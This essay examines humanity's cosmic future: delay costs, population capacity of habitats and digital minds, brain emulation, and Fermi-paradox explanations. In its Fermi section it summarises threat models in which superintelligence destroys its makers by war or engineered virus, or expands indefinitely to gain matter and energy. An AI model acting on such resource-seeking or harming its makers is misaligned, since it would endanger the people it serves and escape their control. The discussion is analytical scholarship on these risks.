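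Weaker dark energy would make the yearly loss smaller than one part in 5 billion, so the shares in the table would be overestimates. Expansion could also reverse, though *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026) calls a collapse of the universe, or "Big Crunch", a remote possibility. A collapse would set a deadline for the Milky Way as well, but if it came in 20 billion years, a delay of 100,000 years would use up only 0.0005 per cent of the time available.

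### Speed inside the galaxy and beyond it

Inside the Milky Way, slow ships reach the same stars as fast ones. Ships that travel at 1 per cent of light speed and pause for 1,000 years at each stop get to the far edge in about 15 million years, compared with 750,000 years for direct flights at 10 per cent. Settlers would reach the farthest stars about 14 million years later. If the settled galaxy lasts a billion years, that delay would take up 1.4 per cent of the time available at those stars, and less at nearer ones.

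Even if the slowest ships took a billion years to settle the disk, the loss would be trivial for a civilization that lasted until the stars went out, but large for one that lasted only a little over a billion years.

A slower ship travelling between galaxies takes longer and can also reach fewer of them, because they keep receding while it travels. There is also much more to lose than within one galaxy. *What kinds of grand futures are there?* estimates that a settled Milky Way could support at least 10²⁹ people, and settlement over intergalactic distances at least 10³⁸, a billion times as many.

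According to Ord, the distance that ships can reach at a constant speed is proportional to that speed, so the number of galaxies they can reach is proportional to the cube of the speed. At 10 per cent of light speed, they could reach a thousandth of the galaxies that light can, or about 20 million. Armstrong and Sandberg instead calculate how far a probe could coast after a single launch.

| Speed (share of light speed) | Share of the reachable universe at constant speed | Galaxies reached by a coasting probe |
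|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 116 million |
| 80% | 51% | 762 million |
| 99% | 97% | 4.13 billion |

On the constant-speed rule, going from 50 to 99 per cent of light speed multiplies the number of galaxies by about 8. For coasting probes it multiplies the number by 36, because the expansion of space gradually slows anything that coasts, and it slows the slower probe much more. By the time distances between galaxies have doubled, a probe launched at 99 per cent of light speed is still moving at 96 per cent, while one launched at 50 per cent has dropped to 28. Ships could avoid most of this by stopping at galaxies along the way and accelerating again. (The number of galaxies in the last column is also lower because Armstrong and Sandberg count only bright ones.)

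A civilization that first spread through the Milky Way at 1 per cent of light speed could still develop fast probes and launch them at other galaxies later. If it launched them 1,500 years later than a civilization that had gone through a singularity, it would miss about 4,500 galaxies out of 20 billion.

Ord points out that a year's delay would be worthwhile if it made ships faster by even one part in 5 billion. A million-year delay would be worthwhile if it made them faster by one part in 15,000, since a small percentage increase in speed increases the volume of space they can reach by about three times that percentage.

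The same trade-off favours waiting even for billions of years. A civilization that launched today at half the speed of light would reach 116 million galaxies. If it waited 10 billion years and then launched at 99 per cent of the speed of light, about four-fifths of the 4.13 billion galaxies reachable at that speed today would have moved out of reach, but it would still reach about 800 million, roughly seven times as many as by launching now at the slower speed. However, the wait would waste 10 billion years of starlight, and rival civilizations might settle some of those galaxies first.

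A civilization on the slow path would lose most of the reachable universe only if its speed were permanently limited. Physics sets the same limit for everyone, but such a civilization might never learn to build machines that survive billions of years in flight, or might refuse to build machines intelligent enough to start a settlement alone. If its coasting probes never exceeded half the speed of light, it would miss 97 per cent of the galaxies it could reach at 99 per cent of the speed of light, however early it began.

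## How many lives a settled galaxy could hold

The number of future lives depends on how many stars people reach and how many people live around each one. Earth supports about 10 billion lives per century, counting each life as a hundred years. Settlers could look for similar planets, build space habitats that run on starlight, or live as digital people, which are minds that run on computers and matter morally as humans do. This choice could change the galaxy's population by a factor of more than ten trillion.

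### Planets and artificial habitats

If some planets around red dwarfs are suitable, the galaxy might have ten billion planets of the right size with the right amount of sunlight. With ten billion people on each, it would support 10²⁰ lives per century. *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) uses a more cautious count of "well over 250 million" rocky planets in habitable zones. With the same population on each, 250 million planets would support 2.5 × 10¹⁸ lives per century.

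A planet catches very little of its star's light. Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's output. Settlers could catch the rest with a Dyson swarm and live in artificial habitats such as O'Neill cylinders, which the physicist Gerard O'Neill proposed in the mid-1970s. People would live on the inside wall of a rotating cylinder, and its spin would hold them there much as gravity holds people to the ground on Earth.

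Newberry estimates the capacity of such habitats by assuming that population scales with available sunlight. With two billion times as much as Earth receives, the Solar System could support about 2 × 10¹⁹ lives per century.

This method gives each person about 16 million watts of sunlight, because most of the light that reaches Earth falls on oceans, deserts and other places where few people live. Growing food for one person would take only about 300,000 watts, based on the 900 square metres of farmland per person estimated for world ships and Earth's average level of sunlight. If energy were the only limit, habitats could therefore hold about 50 times as many people as Newberry supposes.

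But they might run out of building material first. If each person needed 1,000 tonnes of hull, soil, air and radiation shielding, even Newberry's population would require more than three times the mass of the Earth, and the four rocky planets together have only about twice the Earth's mass. His figure looks like a reasonable guess, though perhaps less cautious than he thinks.

### Digital people

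A human brain runs on about 20 watts. Newberry assumes that computers could run conscious minds on sunlight as efficiently as a brain runs on food, and that digital people would get only 1 per cent of the available light. The Sun could then support about 10²³ digital lives per century. Including the 99 per cent of light that goes elsewhere, each would use 2,000 watts of starlight, compared with 16 million watts for each person in a habitat.

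Digital people could also spread more easily. Newberry treats their development as independent of space settlement, but admits that they would make settlement simpler, just as space missions today are simpler without a crew. Wiley points out that for a fully computerized civilization, exploring the galaxy and colonizing it would be the same project. The probes would carry the population, so settlement could advance as fast as exploration.

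### Newberry's estimates and an error in them

Newberry estimates the number of future lives in each of four regions by multiplying lives per century by the number of centuries civilization might last. For Earth, he starts from a projected population of 11 billion and a natural lifespan for humanity of a million years, based partly on how long mammal species usually survive. Other comparisons give lifespans from 100,000 years, based on the age of our own species, to 100 million years, based on the frequency of mass extinctions.

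For the Solar System, he takes a minimum duration of one million years and a maximum of five billion, when the Sun leaves its present phase. Treating every duration in between as equally likely gives an average of 2.5 billion years. For the Milky Way, the maximum is ten trillion years, when few new stars will form. The average is about five trillion, which he halves in case the vacuum of space is unstable and collapses. He uses the same maximum for the reachable universe and assumes that settlers would reach about four billion galaxies.

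His main table gives the results, rounded to powers of ten. The last column recalculates the lives per century from his own inputs.

| Region and kind of life | Centuries | Lives per century | Total lives | Lives per century, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth, biological | 10⁴ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁰ |
| Earth, digital | 10⁴ | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁴ |
| Solar System, biological | 10⁸ | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁷ | 10¹⁹ |
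| Solar System, digital | 10⁷ | 10²³ | 10³⁰ | 10²³ |
| Milky Way, biological | 10¹¹ | 10²⁵ | 10³⁶ | 10³⁰ |
| Milky Way, digital | 10¹¹ | 10³⁴ | 10⁴⁵ | 10³⁴ |
| Reachable universe, biological | 10¹⁰ | 10³⁵ | 10⁴⁵ | 10⁴⁰ |
| Reachable universe, digital | 10¹⁰ | 10⁴⁴ | 10⁵⁴ | 10⁴⁴ |

Newberry's biological figure for the Milky Way, 10²⁵, is too low by a factor of 200,000. He says he multiplied the Solar System's capacity by the number of stars in the galaxy, but 2 × 10¹⁹ times 10¹¹ is 2 × 10³⁰. The mistake carries over into the figure for the reachable universe, and Greaves and MacAskill reprinted the Milky Way figure in their table.

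The correction greatly reduces the advantage of digital people. In Newberry's rows for Earth and the Solar System, a given supply of sunlight supports about 10⁴ times as many digital people as biological ones. In his Milky Way rows the advantage jumps to 10⁹, although nothing about computers or bodies changes between one star and many. With the corrected figure, it is 10⁴ everywhere. Newberry also uses 10⁹ as the general advantage in a worked example. With that advantage, a civilization could double its population by giving digital people a billionth of its resources, whereas with 10⁴ it would have to give them one part in 10,000.

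Greaves and MacAskill's argument from these numbers still holds, because it requires only a very large future and the correction makes the biological future larger. They write that even a 0.01 per cent chance of biological people filling the Milky Way adds 10³² expected lives. With the corrected capacity, the same chance would add 10³⁷.

Some of Newberry's other figures are also inconsistent. His text gives 2.5 trillion years for the Milky Way, while his table gives about ten trillion. The text then gives 50 trillion years for the reachable universe, although the duration is supposed to be the same. These errors change the totals by a factor of about ten. A larger error affects his example of an extreme sceptic. He reports 10²⁸ expected lives, but a 1 in 10,000 chance of settling the Solar System should contribute only about 10²³.

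### Most stars are dimmer than the Sun

Newberry notes that stars differ from the Sun but does not adjust for it. If Sun-like stars, K-type stars and red dwarfs are typically 1, 0.3 and 0.02 times as bright as the Sun, then with Wandel's figures for the share of each type, 100 stars give off as much light as 12 Suns. Rare bright stars add at least as much again, but the brightest of them burn out within tens of millions of years. One-tenth of the Sun's output per star is therefore a sensible round figure for long-term settlement.

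On that figure, 100 billion stars give as much light as ten billion Suns, enough for 2 × 10²⁹ lives per century in habitats or 2 × 10³³ digital ones. *What kinds of grand futures are there?* gives a minimum of 10²⁹ people, which is close to the habitat figure. The number of digital lives is still 10⁴ times larger, since both kinds depend on the same light.

Another problem with Newberry's total for all time is that he multiplies the Sun's brightness by trillions of years, but a star that bright lasts only about ten billion. Red dwarfs last for trillions of years because they burn their fuel slowly, which also makes them much dimmer than the Sun.

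A safer estimate starts from all the light the galaxy's stars will ever produce. The stars still shining have a combined mass of about 20 billion Suns. If they turn 0.1 per cent of that mass into light, which Ord's estimate suggests is an upper limit, they will release about 3.6 × 10⁵⁴ joules. That could support 7 × 10³⁷ biological lives, if each uses 16 million watts for a century, or about 6 × 10⁴¹ digital people under Newberry's assumptions. The biological total is still higher than the 10³⁶ in Newberry's table, but the digital total is less than a thousandth of his 10⁴⁵.

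### Leaving planets matters more than leaving bodies

The next table compares the ways of living in the Milky Way, after adjusting for dim stars. The last row uses the very efficient computers that Bostrom imagined in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

| Way of living | Lives per century | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| On planets | 10²⁰ | |
| In habitats powered by starlight | 2 × 10²⁹ | 2 billion times as many as on planets |
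| As digital people, on Newberry's assumptions | 2 × 10³³ | 10,000 times as many as in habitats |
| As digital people, with Bostrom's computers and all the starlight | 10⁴⁰ | 50 billion times as many as in habitats |

Under Newberry's assumptions, moving from planets to habitats multiplies the population by a factor 200,000 times as large as moving from bodies to computers does, because a planet catches so little starlight. His original figure greatly understated the gain from habitats and greatly overstated the gain from digital life.

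The result depends on computers about as efficient as brains. In the last row of the table, each digital person would use about 0.0004 watts, one fifty-thousandth of what a brain uses. If engineers could achieve that, becoming digital would matter more to the number of lives than leaving planets. Nobody has built anything close to such a computer, so this step is much more speculative than building habitats.

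### Why Bostrom's totals are so much larger

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, estimate that humanity could create about 10³⁵ biological lives, or at least 10⁵⁸ digital ones, over the rest of the universe's life. These totals cover 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ reachable stars, up to a billion times as many as the Milky Way has.

The figures come from Bostrom's 2014 book, and *How big is the cosmic endowment* reprints the derivation. He supposes that a tenth of stars have a planet that people could live on, perhaps after alteration, and that each planet supports a billion people for a billion years. With 10²⁰ stars, the total is:

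10²⁰ stars × 1/10 × 10⁹ people × 10⁷ centuries = 10³⁵ lives

For digital people, Bostrom assumes that Dyson swarms power computers that run close to the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading guide to his book, these computers could perform a total of about 10⁸⁵ operations, enough to emulate 10⁵⁸ human lives at 10²⁷ operations each.

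Bostrom's figures give 10²³ times as many digital lives as biological ones, partly because he compares people on planets with computers that use all of a star's light. Averaged over every star, his planets hold 10⁸ lives per century. Habitats that used all the light of a star like the Sun would hold 2 × 10¹¹ times as many. His computers would multiply the population by another 5 × 10¹⁰, and they run for about ten times as long as his planets stay inhabited. These three factors multiply to 10²³, and about half of its 23 powers of ten come from using all the starlight. The ratio therefore doesn't measure how much more efficient digital life is, and Newberry warns that Bostrom's figures were not meant as a scaling law.

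In his calculation of the lives lost by delay, Bostrom had earlier estimated 10²⁵ minds per star, assuming less efficient computers. His estimate is close to what Newberry's method gives if digital people use all of the star's light instead of 1 per cent.

### Which steps need superintelligence

People would not need superintelligence to live on other planets if they could reach them and make them habitable. Building habitats that use all of a star's light would require robots that can build and repair a Dyson swarm, but industry growing by 2 per cent a year could reach that scale in about 1,500 years. The largest increase in the table under Newberry's assumptions is therefore possible on the slow path.

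Whether people would fill those habitats is less certain. A colony of 4,000 that grew by 2 per cent a year would reach 2 × 10¹⁹ people in about 1,800 years. At half a per cent, it would take about 7,200 years. If birth rates stayed as low as they are in rich countries today, the colony would never reach that size. Newberry's figures estimate how many people a region could support and do not account for how many would choose to have children. Digital people could copy themselves, so they might fill the space much sooner.

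Superintelligence might design digital people from scratch or develop the technology to copy human minds. In surveys, most AI researchers expected machines to match human workers eventually, and Newberry infers from this that digital people are a serious possibility. He grants that digital people are somewhat less likely than such machines, since a machine can do a person's job without being a person. The advances of 2026 make the machines more likely but do little to close this gap in likelihood.

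### Copying a brain

Another possible route is whole-brain emulation, a working computer model of a particular brain. It would require knowing how to copy an intelligent mind, but not how to design one.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an emulation from a simulation. A simulation reproduces the original's outputs, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes of those outputs. A language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer convincingly, but if you asked it about a childhood memory that the diary left out, it would probably invent something plausible. An emulation of the writer's brain would either have the memory or report that it was missing.

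To build one, researchers would have to record how the neurons behave, map the connections between them, and run a model that combines both. Mapping usually means preserving a dead brain, cutting it into extremely thin slices, photographing them with an electron microscope and tracing each neuron from slice to slice. Software does most of the tracing, but people have to check it.

The largest complete map of neural connections so far is of the male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord. It contains over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections (Januszewski and Jain, 2026, *A connectomics milestone*), and reconstructing it took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour (MRC LMB, *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*). The human brain has 86 billion neurons, about 500,000 times as many, so mapping it at the same rate per neuron would take 23 million years of labour.

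Costs have fallen steeply, however. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that reconstructing a neuron cost about $16,500 in the original map of the worm *C. elegans* and about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, reconstructing a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion, and probably more because human neurons are larger. The largest piece of human brain mapped in comparable detail is about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole brain, and researchers had fully checked only 104 of its neurons.

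Researchers can learn a surprising amount about behaviour from a map of the brain's connections. Philip Shiu and colleagues modelled more than 127,000 neurons of a female fly's brain as simple units that add up their inputs and fire at a threshold. They took the strength of each connection from the map, predicted whether it would excite or inhibit, and tuned only one number, the overall synapse strength. When they stimulated the model's taste and touch neurons, it correctly predicted 91 per cent of 164 experimental results on feeding and grooming.

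But the model left out most of the chemicals that change how neurons respond, and it could not learn. Zanichelli and colleagues say that nobody yet knows which biological details a faithful emulation needs. No one has recorded more than 90 per cent of an animal's neurons at once while telling apart individual cells and signals. Light scatters too much in a mouse's brain for researchers to image every neuron deep inside it. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that emulating mammals will require inferring how neurons behave from their structure and chemistry, which researchers would first have to test on worms, flies and fish.

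Computing power is a smaller obstacle. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse neuron takes 0.3 to 4 million operations a second. If human neurons need the same, simulating a whole human brain would take between 3 × 10¹⁶ and 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. Arbital's *Cosmic endowment* gives a rough figure of 10¹⁶, assuming 100 billion neurons with 1,000 synapses each and 100 operations a second per synapse. The article expresses doubt that 100 operations a second would be enough to simulate a synapse faithfully.

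A new Stanford University project aims to build a "digital twin" of the human brain by training a model on data collected over five years, though questions remain about whether it is feasible or useful (The Transmitter, *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human*, 2026). Such a model could predict brain activity well and still be only a simulation. Januszewski and Jain say that modelling all the neurons in a human brain "remains out of reach".

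Brain emulation may become possible for a civilization with thousands of years to work on it. Researchers can take as long as they like to scan a preserved brain, and nothing in known physics rules out mapping all of it. Fewer than 500 people now work directly on emulation, so the current rate of progress is a poor guide to what a determined effort could achieve.

Emulation might not keep a civilization on the slow path for long, though. Hanson, who described a society of emulated people in his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, expects their economy to grow extremely fast because employers could copy a skilled worker as easily as a file. Bostrom and colleagues cite his estimate that cheap human-level machine intelligence could multiply world output by several powers of ten within a few years. Karnofsky likewise expects digital people to speed up progress greatly, since they could copy themselves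 and run at different speeds. A million copies of a good AI researcher might soon build a superintelligence. Emulation could produce digital people before superintelligence, but delaying superintelligence for thousands of years after that would probably require strict limits on copying.

### Whether digital people would be conscious

If digital people had no experiences, a galaxy full of them might have no value in itself. Greaves and MacAskill write that the leading theories in philosophy of mind support the possibility of digital consciousness. Chalmers developed the best-known argument for it in the 1990s. He imagined replacing a person's neurons one at a time with chips that do exactly the same job. The person would behave normally and insist that nothing had changed. Chalmers found it implausible that experience could fade or vanish without the person noticing, and concluded that consciousness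 depends on how the brain is organized, not on what it is made of. Karnofsky also thinks that a sufficiently accurate digital copy of a person would be conscious.

Others think the material or physical structure does matter. The philosopher John Searle compared a simulated mind to a simulated storm, which doesn't get anything wet. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness may depend on being alive, particularly on how a body regulates itself to stay alive. Supporters of integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how the parts of a physical system affect one another, hold that an ordinary computer would have almost no experience even if it emulated a brain perfectly. They think hardware wired like a brain might be conscious.

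Greaves and MacAskill therefore make the question sound more settled than it is. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers by David Bourget and Chalmers, 39 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that some future AI systems will be conscious. The case that emulations would be conscious is stronger than the case for AI systems in general, because an emulation copies the processes that accompany consciousness in people. An AI trained on human writing could describe feelings without having any, because it learned from descriptions by people who had them.

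If digital people outnumber biological ones by 10,000 to one, they contribute as many expected lives as habitats do even if the chance that they are conscious is only 1 in 10,000. With Newberry's uncorrected advantage, a chance of one in a billion would have been enough. But these chances are not independent from one mind to the next, because if computers of a certain kind cannot be conscious, none of the 10³³ minds running on them is. A civilization that had replaced all its biological people with digital ones would then have no conscious people, while one that had kept both would still have its biological people.

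### How to count digital lives

Newberry counts "human-life-equivalents" and assumes that this unit will still make moral sense in the distant future. How fast minds run makes little difference to the total if each hundred years of experience counts as one life. A mind that ran ten times as fast as a human would live through a thousand years in a century, but would use at least ten times as much power.

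Copies are harder to count. Suppose a computer runs exactly the same happy life a million times. Bostrom has argued that running a mind twice produces two experiences, which would make this a million lives. Someone who thinks an exact repetition adds nothing would count only one. The disagreement matters less if the copies live in different surroundings, because their experiences soon diverge and they become different people.

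Digital minds might also be nothing like people. A reader commenting on *How big is the cosmic endowment* objects that such minds could be nearly immortal, feel far stronger pleasures than humans can, or form swarms without clear individual identities. If a single mind occupied all the computers around a star like the Sun, a headcount would be one, while Newberry's method would give 10²³.

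## What the empty sky says about both futures

If humanity could settle the galaxy, so could any civilization that developed the technology earlier. With ships travelling at 1 per cent of light speed, settlers could reach the far edge in about 15 million years, and the Milky Way is about 13.6 billion years old. Yet astronomers have found no trace of an earlier civilization. This conflict is called the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked colleagues at Los Alamos in 1950, "Where are they?" The answer matters with or without a singularity, because whatever stopped everyone else might stop humanity too.

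### Hart's colonists and Tipler's machines

Hart (1975), in *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, turned Fermi's question into an argument. He began with what he called "Fact A", that there are no intelligent beings from outer space on Earth now. He reasoned that if others existed in the galaxy, they would eventually have colonized it, much as people colonized the Earth. Since they are not here, he concluded that they do not exist.

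Hart considered and rejected four kinds of rival explanation. One was that interstellar travel is infeasible, but he calculated that a fusion ship could reach a tenth of light speed and stop again with about nine times its own weight in fuel. Another was that aliens came and left, but that doesn't explain why none of them stayed. A third was that they haven't had time to get here, but at a tenth of light speed a civilization could cross most of the galaxy in 650,000 years, or about twice that if it paused along the way. For this explanation to hold, the first starfarers must have set out within the last two million years of the galaxy's ten-billion-year history, which would be a remarkable coincidence.

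Most proposed explanations are about behaviour: perhaps advanced beings prefer spiritual contemplation, blow themselves up, or keep Earth as a nature reserve. Hart replied that any such explanation must hold for every civilization at every stage of its history. A people who cared only for contemplation in 600,000 BC might have become keen travellers a thousand years later. This is still the best part of his case, since a single civilization that behaved differently would be enough to fill the galaxy.

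In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler replaced Hart's colonists with self-copying probes. Ornstein (1982) pointed out in *Extraterrestrial intelligence* that this avoided the cost and fragility of human-like crews. Tipler (2007) restated the argument in *Intelligent Life in Cosmology*. A probe with present-day rockets would take 40,000 years to reach the nearest star, but its copies would reach every star system in the galaxy within 100 million years. The makers would pay for only the first probe. They might fear losing control of their machines, but Tipler answered that nobody can control distant biological descendants either.

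In their 1983 reply, Carl Sagan and William Newman disputed how fast probes would spread and doubted that civilizations would expand without limit or that colonies would last for millions of years, according to Universe Today. A 1982 letter in Physics Today complained that nobody has enough data to theorize about alien societies. That objection is fair against any claim about what most aliens want, but Hart and Tipler needed only one civilization to behave differently from the rest.

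### Kipping's calculation for the whole universe

*The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, 2026) extends the argument to other galaxies. In its model, a galaxy becomes "infected" when someone in it launches a self-spreading technology or when a wave of that technology arrives from elsewhere. An infected galaxy sends out a wave in every direction, never recovers, and produces no new observers. Kipping uses "infection" only in the mathematical sense, and the technology need not be hostile.

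The model has three parameters: how often waves start in an average galaxy (the spawn rate), how fast they travel, and the earliest time at which one could start. The share of galaxies infected by today is:

share infected = 1 − e^(−k × spawn rate)

Here k depends on the time available and the volume a wave can cover, allowing for the expansion of space. At speeds high enough to matter between galaxies, k grows with the cube of the speed.

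Kipping chose two start times. Rocky planets existed by about 2.8 billion years after the Big Bang, and Earth took 4.5 billion years to produce a technological species, so his cautious start is at 7.3 billion years. His other start, at 4.5 billion years, assumes that planets formed earlier or that evolution sometimes runs faster. The table gives his thresholds for infecting half the universe. I calculated the last column from his formula, under which infecting 99.9 per cent takes about ten times as many waves as infecting half.

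| Speed of the wave | Earliest start after the Big Bang | Half infected if one wave has started per | 99.9% infected if one wave has started per |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of light speed | 7.3 billion years | 240,000 galaxies | 24,000 galaxies |
| 10% of light speed | 4.5 billion years | 1 million galaxies | 100,000 galaxies |
| Nearly light speed | 4.5 billion years | 1 billion galaxies | 100 million galaxies |

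One wave per million galaxies is one for every 100 quadrillion (10¹⁷) stars. If waves were a hundred times as common, the formula would give about one untouched galaxy in 10³⁰, so the observable universe would contain none. The calculation therefore rules out frequent launches of technology that spreads without limit and prevents new civilizations from arising. It is consistent with any number of civilizations that stay at home, stop at the edge of their galaxy, or leave inhabited planets alone.

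It also allows a universe that is half full, with humanity in the empty half. Kipping replies that a universe would pass through the half-full state quickly. But he concedes that observers can arise only in the gaps, so we should not be surprised to find ourselves in one even if 99.9 per cent of galaxies were infected.

Telescopes provide some independent evidence. If slow waves of settlement had filled half the universe, we should see huge altered regions, provided that settled galaxies look different from ordinary ones. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) cites a survey of 100,000 galaxies that found none using more than 85 per cent of its starlight. Waves close to light speed would be much harder to spot, because they would arrive soon after the light that revealed them.

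Readers of Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) objected that nobody knows whether a real machine could survive intergalactic journeys and keep copying itself accurately. If none can, it is easy to explain why we see no visitors from other galaxies, and humanity will not get beyond the Milky Way and its neighbours with or without a singularity.

### If the difficult step is behind us

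Hanson's "Great Filter" is whatever prevents lifeless matter from developing into a civilization that fills space. It could be one very improbable step or several. If it lies in the past, for example at the origin of life, humanity has already been lucky, but if it lies in the future, humanity will probably fail to fill space too.

He also estimated that our descendants have a better than one in a thousand chance of starting to expand at nearly the speed of light within a million years. If every civilization at our stage had that chance, Kipping's threshold of one wave per billion galaxies would allow at most about one such civilization per million galaxies. With more, the waves would already have reached over half the universe. Anyone who thinks civilizations like ours are common must therefore think their chance of expanding this way is tiny.

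Sandberg and colleagues argue that intelligent life could easily be that rare. People usually estimate the number of civilizations by multiplying single best guesses for a series of factors, such as the share of planets with life and the share of those with intelligence. Suppose there are nine factors, and each could be anything from 0 to 0.2. Using the midpoint, 0.1, for all of them gives one civilization per billion stars, or 100 in a galaxy of 100 billion stars, and the chance of an empty galaxy is then 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But drawing each factor at random from its range gives an empty galaxy 21 per cent of the time, because a few low values are enough to make the product tiny.

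The real uncertainty is much wider. Sandberg and colleagues think estimates of how often life begins should span at least 200 powers of ten. Before taking the silence into account, they find a 52 per cent chance that humanity is alone in the galaxy and a 38 per cent chance that it is alone in the observable universe. Failed searches of nearby stars raise these figures only slightly. The absence of settlers raises them to as much as 99.6 per cent for the galaxy and 85 per cent for the observable universe.

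The silence also lowers their median estimate of how often life begins by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, depending on the evidence they use, but lowers their median estimate of how long civilizations last by at most a factor of two. They conclude that the silence is very weak evidence about whether humanity will soon die out. This holds unless scientists can narrow the uncertainty about the earlier steps to less than seven powers of ten, or unless the chance that a civilization becomes detectable turns out to be radically uncertain too.

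If they are right, the galaxy is probably free for humanity to settle, with or without a singularity. A slow civilization would have no rivals to beat, and it would have no reason to infer from the failure of others that it would fail too.

### If civilizations destroy themselves

The radio astronomer Michael Garrett places the filter in our near future. In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (Garrett, 2024), he suggests that civilizations develop superintelligence before they can live on several planets, and that this typically destroys them within 100 to 200 years of their becoming able to communicate by radio. AI in control of weapons might start a nuclear war, or a superintelligence might release a deadly virus because it had no use for living things. Settlements on other worlds would give a species some protection, but Garrett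 thinks they will come too late.

With optimistic assumptions about life, his version of the calculation is:

number of civilizations at any time ≈ 0.01 × average lifetime in years

If civilizations last 100 to 200 years, the Drake equation gives one or two in the galaxy at any time, which would explain why radio telescopes detect nothing, but not why nobody has settled the galaxy. The same equation implies that a new civilization arises every century, or 50 million in five billion years, and AI would have to stop every one of them from spreading.

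An AI that destroyed its makers would explain the empty sky only if it also failed to spread. Garrett writes that a machine civilization would be especially well suited to spreading through the galaxy. He suggests that a nuclear war might destroy both the machines and their makers. But a superintelligence that released a virus would outlive its victims and could then build its own probes.

*Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* (Olson, 2017) argues that a powerful AI would tend to expand unless its designers had carefully prevented it, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more matter and energy. Even if most alien species were "monks who have forsaken all worldly gain", their accidents with AI could be among the largest visible phenomena in the universe.

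AI can explain the absence of visible alien civilizations only if it nearly always destroys civilization before machines can run industry on their own, or if nearly every surviving AI chooses not to expand. A takeover by a misaligned AI fits the evidence no better than a successful human expansion, because either could fill the galaxy, so the empty sky is a poor guide to how dangerous superintelligence would be for its makers.

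Other dangers would leave no machines behind. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) considers a technology that could destroy a civilization if anyone misused it. If a million people had access to it, and each had a one in a billion chance of misusing it in any year, half of all civilizations would be gone within about 700 years. Only one in 10²⁴ would last 56,000 years.

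That risk would eliminate nearly every civilization that took tens of thousands of years to leave home. But at the same yearly risk, 37 per cent of civilizations would survive for 1,000 years, long enough for some to launch ships. A constant danger therefore threatens the slow path much more than the fast one, and explains the silence only if almost every civilization takes the slow path.

Rahvar and Rouhani (2026), in *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy*, find a looser limit. They assume that a million Earth-like planets each produce one technological civilization in five billion years, so a new one appears every 5,000 years on average. If the galaxy typically contains no more than one at a time, civilizations last 5,000 years at most. They stress that this is an upper limit under optimistic assumptions, and that it would be higher if fewer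 planets produced intelligent life. They also calculate that a ship at a tenth of light speed could reach another Earth-like planet in about 3,000 years. As with Garrett's estimate, then, some of the million civilizations could have founded a colony before they died.

### If expansion is hard to see

An expanding civilization might not build anything that astronomers would notice. In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026), the independent researcher Sergey Ivliev imagines AI systems sending small probes to other stars as backups. The probes would carry archives, frozen embryos and instruments. A ten-kilogram probe at 1 per cent of light speed has 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy. A square kilometre of solar collectors near Earth could supply that much in less than two days at ordinary efficiencies. One launch a year for 10,000 years would reach every star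 system within 100 light-years.

Ivliev is answering the astronomer Sergey Popov, who suggested that AI might talk civilizations out of expanding by removing motives such as prestige. Ivliev thinks a rational AI would reject an empire but still want a backup. If a civilization values its survival at all and faces any risk of local disaster, very cheap probes are worth sending.

He concludes that probably no old civilization with this technology ever arose within reach of the Solar System, because even a slow expansion could cross the galaxy in about ten million years. Hidden visitors remain possible, and he recommends looking for small, inactive objects on the Moon and among the asteroids. But he does not claim that quiet probes are common. If they were, they would all have to stay hidden everywhere, and Hart's objection would apply again.

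Quiet expansion would also limit the number of future lives. Visiting every star adds few lives if each system holds only an archive and a repair workshop. Estimates of 10²⁹ or more lives per century in the Milky Way require Dyson swarms, which would give off heat detectable from other galaxies.

### If others are already on their way

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) proposes that expanding civilizations exist but have not reached us yet. It describes these "grabby" civilizations as spreading at a common speed, visibly changing the regions they control, and stopping only where they meet one another.

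The model starts from the puzzle of why humanity seems to have appeared so early. If evolution has to pass several very unlikely steps to produce a species like ours, the chance of passing all of them by a given time grows as that time raised to the number of steps. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable for twice as long has 64 times the chance. Many small stars will shine for trillions of years, so most advanced life should appear far in the future. Grabby civilizations would explain our early arrival by setting a deadline, because any species that arose later would find the universe already taken.

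Hanson and colleagues use Earth's history to estimate the number of steps, assume that humanity appeared at a typical time for a grabby civilization to begin, and infer from the lack of sightings that such civilizations expand fast. On these assumptions, grabby civilizations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe. Humanity could meet one in 200 million to two billion years, and each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies.

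That would greatly reduce the largest estimates of humanity's future. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach at light speed, and humanity's share would be between one in 700 and one in 200,000. The other galaxies would also contain lives, but they would not be humanity's descendants.

Most delays would not stop humanity from filling the Milky Way. Settlers who need 15 million years would finish long before any rival arrived. If humanity met rivals in 200 million years, even a 100,000-year pause would shrink the volume it eventually settled by only about 0.15 per cent. Low speed would shrink it much more. In 200 million years, a front moving at 1 per cent of light speed covers two million light-years, not quite the present distance to Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy. Rivals moving at more than half the speed of light would take nearly everything else.

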